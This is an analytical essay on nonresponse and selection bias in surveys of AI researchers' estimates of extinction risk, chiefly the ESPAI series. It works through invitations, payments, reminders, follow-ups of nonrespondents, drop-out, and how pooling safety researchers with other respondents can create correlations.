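*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. The organisers could count the audience, so the response rate is known. Of about 180 people who attended, 129 (72%) answered the survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, and 89 people could be matched across the two. But most of the selection took place before the event. The hosts advertised it mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. The speaker was Nate Soares, a co-author of the paper and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced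 AI could wipe out humanity. He spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Half of the matched audience worked outside academia, 13 were retired and only eight were faculty or academic researchers. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the dates and populations differ, but the audience was clearly not typical of Harvard or the country, despite a 72% response rate.

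In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. Among the Harvard audience, familiarity with arguments about AI risk did not correlate significantly with people's estimates before the talk. There may be no such association among people who go to public lectures, or collider bias could have hidden one if some people came because they had followed the debate for years and others because they were frightened. The sample was also small. With 89 people, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one.

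### What the invitation gives away

Müller and Bostrom appealed directly to sceptics to take part in their survey. ESPAI's organisers try to avoid putting sceptics off. Their 2023 invitation called the topic "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

Recipients could still work out more than the invitation told them. Grace and colleagues put some of their names in the emails, along with three affiliations (the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts), and linked to earlier surveys in the series. AI Impacts doubts that the links revealed much, because the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, and the page on the 2022 survey does not mention extinction until some way down. But someone who already knew the series would not need to follow a link, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients are more likely to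 know it after each round that attracts press coverage.

It is hard to say how many respondents recognised the organisers. At least four did in 2024, when they mentioned Katja Grace by her first name in their written comments, but most people who recognise a name have no reason to write it down. AI Impacts therefore relies on indirect evidence. It was almost unknown in 2016, yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% that year, the same as in 2023. Respondents who had studied in Asia were presumably less likely to know of a Californian research project, but they gave a higher median extinction risk (10%) than those who had studied in North America or Europe (5%).

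Both facts are good evidence that recognition did not produce the 5% median, but weaker evidence about the regional comparison. If the organisers' names attracted additional worried respondents in North America but hardly any in Asia, the North American estimates would be too high and the true gap between the regions would be wider than the survey shows.

The questionnaire also reveals the topic, and people can look at up to three pages of it before they have to answer anything. Only the third of these pages mentions human extinction. This can't have a very large effect. If 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, about 490 people did so in 2023, in addition to the 2,778 who responded. In that survey, 38% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome. Even if all 490 would have given a lower probability, the share would fall only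 to about 32%.

Even a vague invitation about "the future of AI progress" will appeal more to people who like to think about the future of AI. Grace and colleagues point out that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would outperform humans at every task. Enthusiasts were therefore a small part of the sample, but they may still have been more likely to respond, because nobody knows their share of the population. If it is 3%, they were heavily overrepresented. The top category is also narrow. At least 1,113 respondents, or 40% of all participants, had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of such machines.

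Vague wording in the invitation may prevent bias in the correlation between respondents' traits and their risk estimates, even if interested people are still more likely to reply. Interest alone does not distort that correlation, and leaving risk out of the invitation makes it less likely that concern about risk will also affect who replies.

### The trial of logos and affiliations

In 2022, Grace tested different senders by sending the survey under various combinations of Oxford, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), MIRI and AI Impacts, or under no organisation. FHI studied threats to humanity's survival, so the names ranged from neutral to strongly associated with AI risk. All the combinations of logos got response rates of 8–9% before reminders.

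Results varied more with the stated affiliation. Invitations naming Oxford alone did especially well, and those naming Oxford with FHI did especially badly. Grace attributed this to noise, but the name of an institute concerned with human extinction could also have put people off. Her trial could not distinguish the two explanations because, as she writes, it "was not a careful scientific experiment". She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time and concentrated on whatever seemed promising.

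Even if the organisers had divided the roughly 4,300 invitations equally among five versions, they would have missed small effects. Each version would have gone to about 860 people. With a typical response rate of 8.5%, a comparison of two versions would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in response rate of about 4 percentage points, and smaller batches could reveal only larger differences.

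A more basic problem is that a logo can change who responds without changing how many do. Suppose that 40% of researchers are concerned and that, with no logo, 8.5% of both concerned and unconcerned researchers reply. A MIRI logo might raise the response rate to 11.5% among the concerned, who know and like its work, and lower it to 6.5% among the rest. The overall rate would still be 8.5%, but the concerned share of respondents would rise from 40% to 54%.

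To detect this, organisers would have to assign the versions at random and compare the answers as well as the response rates. Splitting ESPAI's 2023 invitations between two versions would have produced nearly 1,400 answers to each, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the share of concerned respondents. Comparing a correlation between the two versions would require more answers, because each version's respondents would have to be divided again by the trait.

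### When payment changes who answers

In *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000), Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed a general explanation of why the same invitation attracts one person and repels another. Each feature of a request, such as its topic, sponsor, length or payment, has a positive or negative *leverage*, which is how much it matters to a particular person. Its effect on the decision also depends on its *saliency*, which is how prominent the request makes it. The topic of extinction might have strong positive leverage for a researcher who worries about AI, but negative leverage for one who thinks research on extinction risk does harm. Leaving the topic out of the invitation reduces its saliency for both.

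Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko measured the effect of a survey's topic in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They recruited groups with an obvious stake in some subject, such as teachers and new parents, and varied the topic of the survey they asked people to take. People's odds of cooperating were about 40% higher when the topic was likely to interest them.

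That gives a rough idea of how much selection an AI survey might face. If 13% of unconcerned researchers reply and concern raises the odds of replying by 40%, about 17% of concerned researchers will reply, a selection ratio of 1.3. If 40% of the population is concerned, 47% of respondents will be concerned. The effect in ESPAI could be smaller, because its invitation leaves out the part of the topic that worried people care about most. It could also be larger, because the belief that a technology may end humanity is probably a stronger motive to reply than a teacher's opinions about schools.

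Payment matters in this theory because it gives people a reason to respond that is unrelated to the topic. In the experiment that accompanied the theory, a $5 payment raised participation more among people who took little part in community life than among very active people, who already tended to cooperate. *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (2006), by Groves and colleagues, tested whether payments mainly bring in people with less interest in the topic, with mixed results.

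The table shows why there is no general answer. It assumes that 40% of researchers are concerned. In all three cases with payment, the response rate almost doubles, but the effect on the sample differs between them.

| | Concerned people who answer | Unconcerned people who answer | Response rate | Concerned share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 12% | 6% | 8.4% | 57% |
| Payment adds 8 points to both | 20% | 14% | 16.4% | 49% |
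| Payment multiplies both equally | 23.4% | 11.7% | 16.4% | 57% |
| Payment appeals more to the concerned | 26% | 10% | 16.4% | 63% |

An incentive brings in people who are indifferent to the topic if boredom keeps them away and the money is enough to overcome it. It brings in more of the same kinds of respondents if it strengthens whatever inclination people already had, for example by persuading them to open an email they would otherwise have put off. It can even make the sample less representative. ESPAI's $50 for a median of 16 minutes' work comes to nearly $190 an hour, which is a lot to a student but may not be to a senior researcher at an AI company. If students are more worried about AI risk, the payment could skew the sample toward worried people.

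A payment can also make the average more accurate while distorting a correlation. Suppose that 40% of junior and 40% of senior researchers are concerned, and that without payment both groups respond as in the table's first row. The survey would overstate concern but correctly find no difference between the groups. Now suppose that payment adds 8 percentage points to juniors' response rates and has no effect on seniors. Among respondents, 49% of juniors and 57% of seniors would be concerned. The overall average would be closer to the truth, but seniors would falsely appear more concerned than juniors, with an odds ratio of 1.4.

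### The 2023 payment pilot

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts put the email addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 and nothing to the next 1,003, each group being about 5% of the list. It invited both groups on 11 October. Grace and colleagues report that within four days the paid group had "substantially higher response rates". They then offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group.

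Because the pilot assigned the offer at random, it is much better evidence than the logo trial. It was also large enough for its purpose. If 8% of the emails failed, as in the survey as a whole, about 920 people in each group could have replied. If 10% of the unpaid group replied, the pilot had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 4 percentage points in the response rate.

The comparison was far too small to show whether the money changed the mix of opinions. Response rates of, say, 10% and 15% would have produced about 90 and 140 answers. The concerned share would then have to differ by about 18 points between the groups for an 80% chance of detection, but the largest change in the table is 8 points. Detecting a change of 8 points would take around 600 answers from each group. The survey had enough working addresses for that, more than 18,000, but thousands of people would have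 gone unpaid and fewer would have responded. AI Impacts has since suggested paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. This would show whether people who need a larger payment hold different views, without reducing the incentive for anyone else.

The offer was also worth more in some countries than in others. Respondents could usually choose between a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard and a donation to charity, but the payment company would not send rewards to some participants, and the invitation warned that only donations would be available in certain countries. If payment mainly attracts indifferent people, fewer of them would respond in countries where it was hardest to collect, which could distort comparisons between regions.

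### Advance notice and reminders

Grace and colleagues also announced the survey in advance, on 5 October to the pilot groups and on 10 October to everyone else. They invited questions and discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back. This may have won over some doubters, but the advance notice also gave curious people several days to look up the organisers, which partly offsets the benefit of a vague invitation.

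The main group received its invitation on 15 October and reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and the survey closed on the 24th. In 2022, reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% to 17%. But Groves and Peytcheva found that response rates are a poor guide to bias, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Suppose 57% of the people who reply first are concerned. If they reply first because they are the most enthusiastic, the share might be only 40% among those who need reminding, and doubling the response would lower the overall share to about 49%. If those who need reminding are just busier, it would stay at 57%. The organisers know when each answer arrived, so they can find out which case is closer to the truth.

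## Finding out how those who did not answer differ

After a survey closes, its organisers can learn something about the people who did not answer by looking them up, asking them again, comparing early answers with late ones, and checking where those who started the questionnaire gave up. However, AI Impacts notes that the large 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues does not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias.

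### Looking nonrespondents up

Public sources such as university web pages, LinkedIn and Google Scholar have information about AI researchers whether or not they answer surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used these sources to compare 406 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI with 399 randomly chosen nonrespondents. The paper's main text reports only 352 respondents; the other 54 may have started the survey without finishing it. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, making their best guesses from what they could find online.

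The 2023 results are relative to the overall response rate. For example, 61% for industry means that about 9% of the people invited from industry answered, compared with 15% of everyone invited. The table gives the 2016 results in the same form where possible. As before, a tilde marks a calculated number.

| Trait | 2016 respondents | 2016 nonrespondents | 2016 relative response | 2023 relative response |
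|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | ~60% | 66% |
| Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | ~91% | 84% |
| Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | ~111% | – |
| North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | ~111% | – |
| Average citations | 2,740 | 4,528 | – | 69% for people with at least 1,000 |
| Average years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | – | – |
| Work in industry | – | – | – | 61% |

Women and highly cited researchers were less likely to answer in both years, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the 2016 paper, respondents had 39% fewer citations on average than nonrespondents and had started their PhDs two and a half years later, and the proportion of women among them was about half that among nonrespondents. All three differences were statistically significant. Grace and colleagues call the differences small, but that is fair only for the regions, where no difference was significant.

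Traits like these overlap, so the same missing people can affect several rows. For example, if senior researchers are more likely to work in industry, a low response from senior people will also look like a low response from industry. In their 2019 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues addressed this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. They found that respondents were more often academics and had lower h-indexes (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written) than nonrespondents.

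Relative response rates also make the gaps between groups look smaller than they are, because the overall rate includes the group being compared with it. If 30% of the people invited in 2023 worked in industry and 9.2% of them answered, then 17.5% of everyone else must have answered for the overall rate to be 15%. People outside industry would have been 1.9 times as likely to answer as people in it.

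Samples of a few hundred people can only reveal fairly large differences. With 406 and 399 people, the 2016 comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 percentage points in a trait that 30% of researchers have, so the 4-point gap for Asia could easily be real. The 2023 figure for women is also imprecise, because only about one in ten of the people compared were women. If women made up 10% of those invited, the sample of respondents would have included about 24 women, and the 95% confidence interval around the 66% figure would be roughly 43% to 98%.

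### What a demographic comparison can show

None of these differences seems large enough to change the average risk estimate much. If a third of the people invited had studied in Asia and their estimates were 5 percentage points higher than everyone else's, a relative response rate of 84% would lower the survey's mean by about 0.3 points. AI Impacts notes that this bias is in the opposite direction from the one critics worry about, because respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction risks.

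The shortage of industry researchers could matter more. If they made up 30% of those invited but 18% of respondents, and their estimates also differed from everyone else's by 5 percentage points, the mean would be off by about 0.6 points. But industry and academic respondents gave the same median extinction risk (5%), so there is little sign of even that much bias.

If industry and academic researchers are about equally worried, the number of each who answered is almost no guide to how many worried people answered. A sample could match the invited population perfectly on employer, gender, region and citations and still contain twice as many worried people as it should. The comparison can reveal selection on concern only if it includes a trait that strongly predicts concern. Reweighting the answers to correct the demographic mix has the same limitation.

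Grace and colleagues say in the 2016 paper that they can rule out a large bias due to the traits they measured, but not one due to other traits. They also found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task, so a shortage of senior people was unlikely to bias those forecasts. But that check was about timing, and a person who expects such machines soon may not expect them to be dangerous.

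A better comparison would use public evidence of concern about AI risk. Many people signed two widely publicised letters about AI safety that appeared a few months before the 2023 survey. The organisers could check which of the 18,459 people with working addresses had signed either letter. If 2% had, that would be about 370 people. If 20% of these signatories answered the survey, compared with 15% of people overall, the organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

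Researchers could also compare the response rates of people who signed public letters about AI risk with those of other people, separately for industry and academia. This would help them judge whether a correlation between sector and risk estimates is biased, which happens when concern affects response more strongly in one sector than in the other. The numbers would be small, though, and people who sign public letters are unusually committed. Even if signatories were twice as likely to answer as other people, someone who privately puts the risk at 10% might not be.

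### Asking nonrespondents again

The most direct way to find out what nonrespondents think is to persuade some of them to answer. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom describe trying this with 17 nonrespondents chosen at random from the 100 most-cited researchers in the field and 11 from a group from PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. They pressed them by personal email, explaining that an answer would help to measure bias. Three of the 28 answered, two of them from the most-cited group.

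Müller and Bostrom compared the three new estimates of when machines would reach human-level intelligence with those they already had. The two highly cited researchers expected it earlier than both the mean and the median of their group. The PT-AI respondent expected it earlier than the mean but later than the median.

This last person's date for a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2 years earlier than the PT-AI group's mean but 169 years later than its median. A few people must have given extremely distant dates, which pulled the mean far above the typical answer. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expect human-level machines later, but this person did expect them much later than a typical member of the group.

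Müller and Bostrom also say that the sample is too small for a confident judgment. Even if half of all nonrespondents were firm sceptics, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three who answered was one, and the real chance would be higher because firm sceptics would be harder to persuade to answer. Even a larger follow-up of this kind would not have shown whether nonrespondents were less worried, because the other 25 people still did not answer and Müller and Bostrom had asked about timing.

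A useful follow-up today would need far more answers. The organisers could, for example, choose 300 nonrespondents at random and ask them only the extinction question. If 180 replied, comparing their answers with the 2,637 answers to the extinction questions in 2023 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points in the share of people who are concerned. Comparing industry with academia would be harder. If 54 of the 180 worked in industry, the organisers could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 percentage points or more between the two groups of nonrespondents.

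If 30% of the 180 people who answered were concerned, the true share among all 300 could still be anywhere between 18% and 58%, because 120 did not answer. But instead of guessing about 85% of the people they invited, the organisers would be guessing about 40% of a random sample of them.

It is not clear how to persuade that many people. In the discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter who was sceptical of the 15% response rate suggested inviting only about 4,000 people and offering each of them $100. Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The commenter found this hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant. The question was not resolved in the thread, but researchers who ignored an offer of $50 may not respond to a larger one. Asking a single question might work better than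 offering more money, because it takes a minute to answer, while the full survey takes about 15 minutes.

### People who refuse because of their opinions

Some people decline a survey because they object to it. Müller and Bostrom quote the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 PT-AI conference who had criticised AI research for decades. He wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", which in his view ignored "the failure of all work in AI". They call this a characteristic response. Dreyfus would presumably have given a very late date for human-level machine intelligence, or none at all, so his refusal made the survey's forecasts slightly earlier.

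In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take ESPAI a link where they could quickly explain why. Only 12 people used it, although the survey went to nearly 20,000 addresses. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, namely campaigns to slow down AI and more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

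Two out of 12 is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 48%. That interval is valid only if the 12 were typical of nonrespondents, and they were not, since they explained why they didn't respond. People with a complaint are probably more likely to use such a link than people who never read the email. But AI Impacts notes that even an innocent explanation such as lack of time can hide a bias, because the same person might have found the time if they were more worried about AI.

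AI Impacts treats this tiny poll as a hint that such objections could account for about 10% of nonrespondents. It thinks the real share is probably lower and that even 10% would have little effect on the results. The arithmetic supports this for the average. If 85% of those invited do not answer, and a tenth of them refuse because they think the risk is negligible, these refusers make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If 40% of everyone else is concerned, the true share of concerned people is 36.6%, so the survey's figure of 40% would be only 3.4 points too high.

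Refusals could affect a correlation more if they are concentrated in one group. Suppose all the refusers are academics, who make up 70% of those invited. The true share of concerned people would then be 35% in academia and 40% in industry, but the survey would find 40% in both.

People who decline a survey may object to those running it as well as to its questions. Critics have linked ESPAI's organisers to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Grace as saying that, if this is the criticism, "it's probably hard to head off". She added that she doesn't know what all her colleagues believe about extinction risk and that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than people think. But a researcher who distrusts the movement will decide whether to reply based on its reputation, and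 inviting more people won't change that.

### Comparing early and late answers

Organisers can look for nonresponse bias without contacting anyone again by comparing people who answered at once with people who answered only after several reminders. The late respondents would have been nonrespondents if the organisers had closed the survey a few days earlier, so their opinions may resemble those of the people who never replied.

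What a comparison like this reveals depends on what one assumes about the nonrespondents. Suppose a survey has a 15% response rate, and 45% of the earlier half of respondents are concerned, compared with 40% of the later half. If nonrespondents are just like the later half, the true share is about 40%, and the survey's overall figure of 42.5% is only slightly too high. But if concern keeps falling by 5 points with each further 7.5% of the people invited, until it reaches zero, the true share is about 17%. The survey's answers are the same in both cases, so they can't show which assumption is right.

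The assumption that late respondents resemble nonrespondents is most plausible when the nonrespondents are busy or forgetful. It is least plausible for people like Dreyfus, who object to the questionnaire, because reminders do not persuade them to answer. It also fails for people whose spam filter caught every message. If the late respondents were just busy, their answers could match the early ones perfectly even though thousands of sceptics never answered.

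ESPAI's short schedule makes the comparison even weaker. In 2023, even the latest respondents had answered within about nine days of the main invitation, so their lateness is little evidence of reluctance. Early respondents in the main group may simply have checked their email in the first day or two. The organisers would also have to leave out the initially unpaid pilot group, who were offered $50 only after the survey had started, because some of them may have answered late for the money.

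Early and late answers are still worth comparing, since the organisers already have the data. Splitting the 2,637 answers to the 2023 extinction questions into an early and a late half would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points in the share of concerned people. A difference in the correlation between a trait and concern would have to be larger to be detected as reliably. If 30% of respondents had the trait and 40% were concerned, the odds ratio between the two would have to differ by a factor of about 1.6 between the halves. The comparison could therefore detect the strongest patterns of selective response, but not the weaker ones that medical researchers have measured.

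Grace and colleagues do not compare early and late respondents in their 2023 appendix on participation bias, and AI Impacts does not mention such a comparison in its account of how it checks for bias. Finding that early respondents were much more worried than late ones would be a clear warning of nonresponse bias, but finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring.

### Skipped questions and drop-out

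Most of the 738 people who took part in the 2022 ESPAI never saw its extinction question, because the organisers put most questions to only a random subset of respondents, as they did again in 2023. Critics have claimed that only about 3% of the researchers contacted answered the question, which would be about 130 of roughly 4,300. Even if that is right, it doesn't mean that the other participants avoided the question.

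About 17% of those invited took the survey, and about 18% of those who took it answered this version of the question, which is how the overall figure comes to 3%. Random assignment accounts for almost all of the second reduction, so only the first could introduce much self-selection.

Random assignment makes the results less precise. If 40% of respondents are concerned, the standard error is about 4.3 points for a sample of 130, compared with 1.8 points for all 738. This is a serious limitation for studying correlations. If analysts split the 130 people into two equal groups, the shares of concerned people would have to differ by about 24 points for the analysts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Failing to find a correlation in so small a sample would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

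In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of respondents answered each question, excluding demographic questions, requests for comments, and questions that appeared only after certain answers. Respondents were most likely to skip a question about when machines could fully replace AI researchers, which 90.3% answered. Nobody skipped the question that asked them to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, but Grace and colleagues think this was because the software did not let respondents continue without answering.

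Someone who objected to that question could therefore avoid it only by leaving the survey. But AI Impacts calculates that 97% of all respondents answered it, and nearly as many answered the extinction question near the end.

AI Impacts also tested the worst case, in which the 5% who did not reach the end were the least worried people in the survey, and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried of the rest. If these people were added back at the bottom of the distribution, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which in 2023 was still an estimate of 5%.

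The share of people whose estimates reach a given threshold changes a little more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Under the same assumption, the 51% would fall to about 46%.

The 2024 median is less secure. Portfolio reports that 1,489 of the 1,580 people in the analysis (94%) answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, and 51% of those who answered gave a probability of at least 10%. If the other 91 had all given lower probabilities, that share would be 48% and the median would fall below 10%. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a few missing answers can be enough to move the median from 10% to 5%. This is a worst case, and its effect is modest compared with the uncertainty about people who never took the survey, but it is a reason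 not to make too much of the median's rise from 5% to 10% since 2023.

AI Impacts also infers from the low drop-out rate that probably few researchers avoided the survey because they disliked questions about extinction. If many had, some of those who did not expect the questions should have quit when they reached them, but hardly anyone did. The argument has some force, because most people would have come to the topic without warning. But it is easier to ignore an email than to abandon a questionnaire after ten minutes, with a $50 payment for finishing. The people most hostile to the topic may also have known the survey series and never opened this one.

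A survey with a high completion rate can also include people who would rather not have given a number. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80% and others thought it was low, but a third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. ESPAI's respondents could skip the extinction questions, but only about one in twenty of those who reached them did. Some of the others may have typed 5% or 10% to mean "I don't know". Such guesses could weaken a correlation if they have little to do with people's traits, though this would not be nonresponse bias.

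Organisers can also remove answers. In 2023, 196 respondents (7%) said that some development was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and Grace and colleagues deleted those answers. This affected timing forecasts but not risk estimates. AI Impacts notes that O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded 20% of their completed surveys. If the reasons for excluding people are related to their opinions, removing a fifth of them could cause more bias than all the skipped questions in ESPAI.

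### People who look at the questions and leave

AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any. Their absence can't have changed the overall share of concerned people much. If 40% of those who answered were concerned, the share among everyone who looked would be between 34% (if nobody who left was concerned) and 49% (if everyone who left was). It is probably much closer to 40%, since some people must have left for reasons unrelated to their views on AI, such as a phone call or a small screen.

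The same 490 or so people could have a larger effect on a correlation. Suppose that 30% of the 2,778 respondents work in industry and the rest in academia, and that 40% of each group is concerned, so the survey finds an odds ratio of 1 for industry compared with academia. If all 490 were unconcerned academics, including them would lower the concerned share in academia to 32% and raise the odds ratio to about 1.4. If they all worked in industry instead, the concerned share there would fall to 25% and the odds ratio to about 0.5. The share changes more in industry because that group is smaller.

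The organisers could narrow this range with little effort. Each person receives a private link, so the organisers may be able to tell who opened theirs without answering. They could look these people up, as they did with the 589 nonrespondents, and send them a single question about why they left. People who have opened the survey should be easier to reach than the other 15,000 or so nonrespondents, who apparently never looked at the questions.

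## Safety researchers in the sample

Even if everyone answered, a survey about AI could mislead by mixing safety researchers, whose work focuses on reducing severe risks from AI, with other researchers. Safety researchers usually know the arguments about these risks better and worry about them more. A few of them in a sample can create a correlation between knowledge and concern that doesn't exist within either group.

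### How pooling creates a correlation

Suppose a survey measures familiarity with AI risk arguments on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers outside safety average 3 for familiarity and 8% for their risk estimates, while safety researchers average 8 and 30%. Within each group, the standard deviation is 1.5 for familiarity and 10 percentage points for risk estimates. The two are uncorrelated within each group, so a vision researcher who knows the arguments well is no more worried than one who has never heard them.

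If an analyst pools the groups, and p is the share of safety researchers in the sample, then:

pooled covariance = covariance within groups + p × (1 − p) × gap in familiarity × gap in risk

The covariance within groups is zero, but the gaps are 5 steps and 22 points. If safety researchers are 3% of the sample, the pooled covariance is 0.03 × 0.97 × 5 × 22 = 3.2. The gaps also add to the variances, which become 2.98 for familiarity and 114.1 for risk. The correlation is therefore:

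3.2 ÷ √(2.98 × 114.1) = 0.17

The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column is the slope of a line fitted to all respondents, in points of risk per step of familiarity.

| Safety researchers in the sample | Mean risk estimate | Pooled correlation | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2% | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 3% | 8.7% | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.2% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 12.4% | 0.53 | 2.8 |
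| 50% | 19.0% | 0.63 | 3.2 |

A small group affects the correlation far more than the average. If safety researchers make up 3% of the sample, they raise the mean risk estimate by only 0.7 points. But in a sample of 1,000, those 30 people would produce the entire correlation of 0.17. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.23, so the organisers would report a clear association.

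Pooling safety researchers with other respondents can also reverse a correlation. If familiarity and risk estimates had a correlation of −0.3 within each group, so that better-informed people were less worried, a sample with 20% safety researchers would show a positive correlation of 0.39.

### When the pooled correlation is a fact about the population

If safety researchers are 3% of the target population, the correlation of 0.17 is correct. A randomly chosen AI researcher who knows the arguments well is more likely to work on safety, so it is right to expect a higher risk estimate from them.

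In this example, familiarity with the arguments doesn't change anyone's estimate. A pooled correlation can accurately predict who is worried without showing why they are worried, so it doesn't establish that explaining the arguments to other researchers would worry them.

If safety researchers are 3% of the population but 20% of the sample, the correlation of 0.53 is wrong even as a description of the population. Differences in response rates alone could produce that gap only if safety researchers were about eight times as likely to answer as other people. Smaller differences would also distort the correlation. If safety researchers were twice as likely to answer, they would make up 5.8% of the sample and the correlation would be 0.28.

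Belonging to the safety community affects whether people respond and is associated with both familiarity and concern, which is enough to cause collider bias in the full sample. The correlation between familiarity and concern remains correct when members and non-members are analyzed separately.

An analyst with a pooled correlation therefore needs to know how many safety researchers are in the sample, how many are in the population, and whether the correlation persists when the groups are analysed separately. The ESPAI organisers have published an indirect answer to the first question.

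### What ESPAI's questions about prior thought show

AI Impacts thinks safety researchers are probably more likely to take ESPAI, since many know of the survey and are enthusiastic about it, but argues that they are too few to matter much. It estimates their share from a question about how much thought respondents have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, 10.3% chose the top option, "a great deal", which came with the example "This has been a particular interest of mine". AI Impacts reasons that safety researchers would very likely choose this option, which makes 10.3% a rough upper bound on their share of respondents.

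The bound is reasonable as an upper limit, but the sample probably included far fewer safety researchers, because philosophers, science-fiction enthusiasts and critics of the debate could all choose the same option. A few safety researchers may have chosen "a lot" instead, but hardly enough to outnumber these other respondents.

A group that small cannot have produced the 5% median. Even if the 10.3% had given the highest estimates in the survey, the median without them would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of all recorded answers, which was also 5%. The group could have affected the mean more. If its estimates averaged 50%, removing them would lower the mean on the general extinction question from 16.2% to about 12.3%.

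A limit of 10.3% still allows a substantial bias in a correlation, because that share of safety researchers would produce a correlation of 0.40 in the pooling example. The limit also doesn't show whether safety researchers are over-represented. If 1% of AI researchers worked on safety, a sample in which 5% did would fall within the limit but over-represent them by a factor of five.

AI Impacts has a stronger argument for the median, which is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction risk. The example for "a little" was that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Such people are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of concern about AI risk, and few of them would recognise the organisers.

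This is good evidence that highly motivated, worried researchers did not produce the headline result, though it doesn't rule out every kind of selection. The phrase "the future of AI progress" might put off someone who has given the subject little thought because it seems absurd, but not someone equally uninformed who feels uneasy about it. This is a much weaker motive than the ones critics usually have in mind.

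The same check does not rule out bias in the difference between the 5% median in this group and the 9% median among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". AI Impacts' argument gives a reason to distrust that difference. If people who have hardly thought about AI risk cannot decide whether to respond based on their concern about it, but people who know the subject and the organisers can, then concern affects response more strongly in the second group. As the earlier examples showed, this biases comparisons between groups.

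A small amount of selection could create a difference in median estimates between people who have thought a lot about AI risk and people who have thought little about it. Suppose that 45% of each group would give an estimate of at least 10%, and that concern has no effect on response among people who have thought little. Among people who have thought a lot, suppose those with the higher estimates are 1.3 times as likely to answer, which is roughly the ratio that experiments on topic interest suggested. The share with estimates of at least 10% would then be 52% among respondents who had thought a lot. Because answers cluster at 5% and 10%, raising that share above half could move the group's median from 5% to 10%.

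Safety researchers could also account for the difference without any selection. The median among the at least 1,113 people who had thought more about the subject was 9%, so the middle of this group probably fell between those who answered 5% and those who answered 10%. If 47% of them answered 5% or less, 3% gave an estimate between 5% and 10%, and the rest gave at least 10%, removing about 70 people with high estimates would bring the median down to 5%. Those 70 people would be 2.5% of all respondents, well within AI Impacts' bound.

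Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. Selective response would still be a problem even if people were randomly assigned to think about it.

The size of the association is also in some doubt. On the question where respondents divided 100% among outcomes, one table in the 2024 preprint has 71% of those who had thought more giving the extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. Another table gives a median of 5% for both groups. The tables cannot both be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%.

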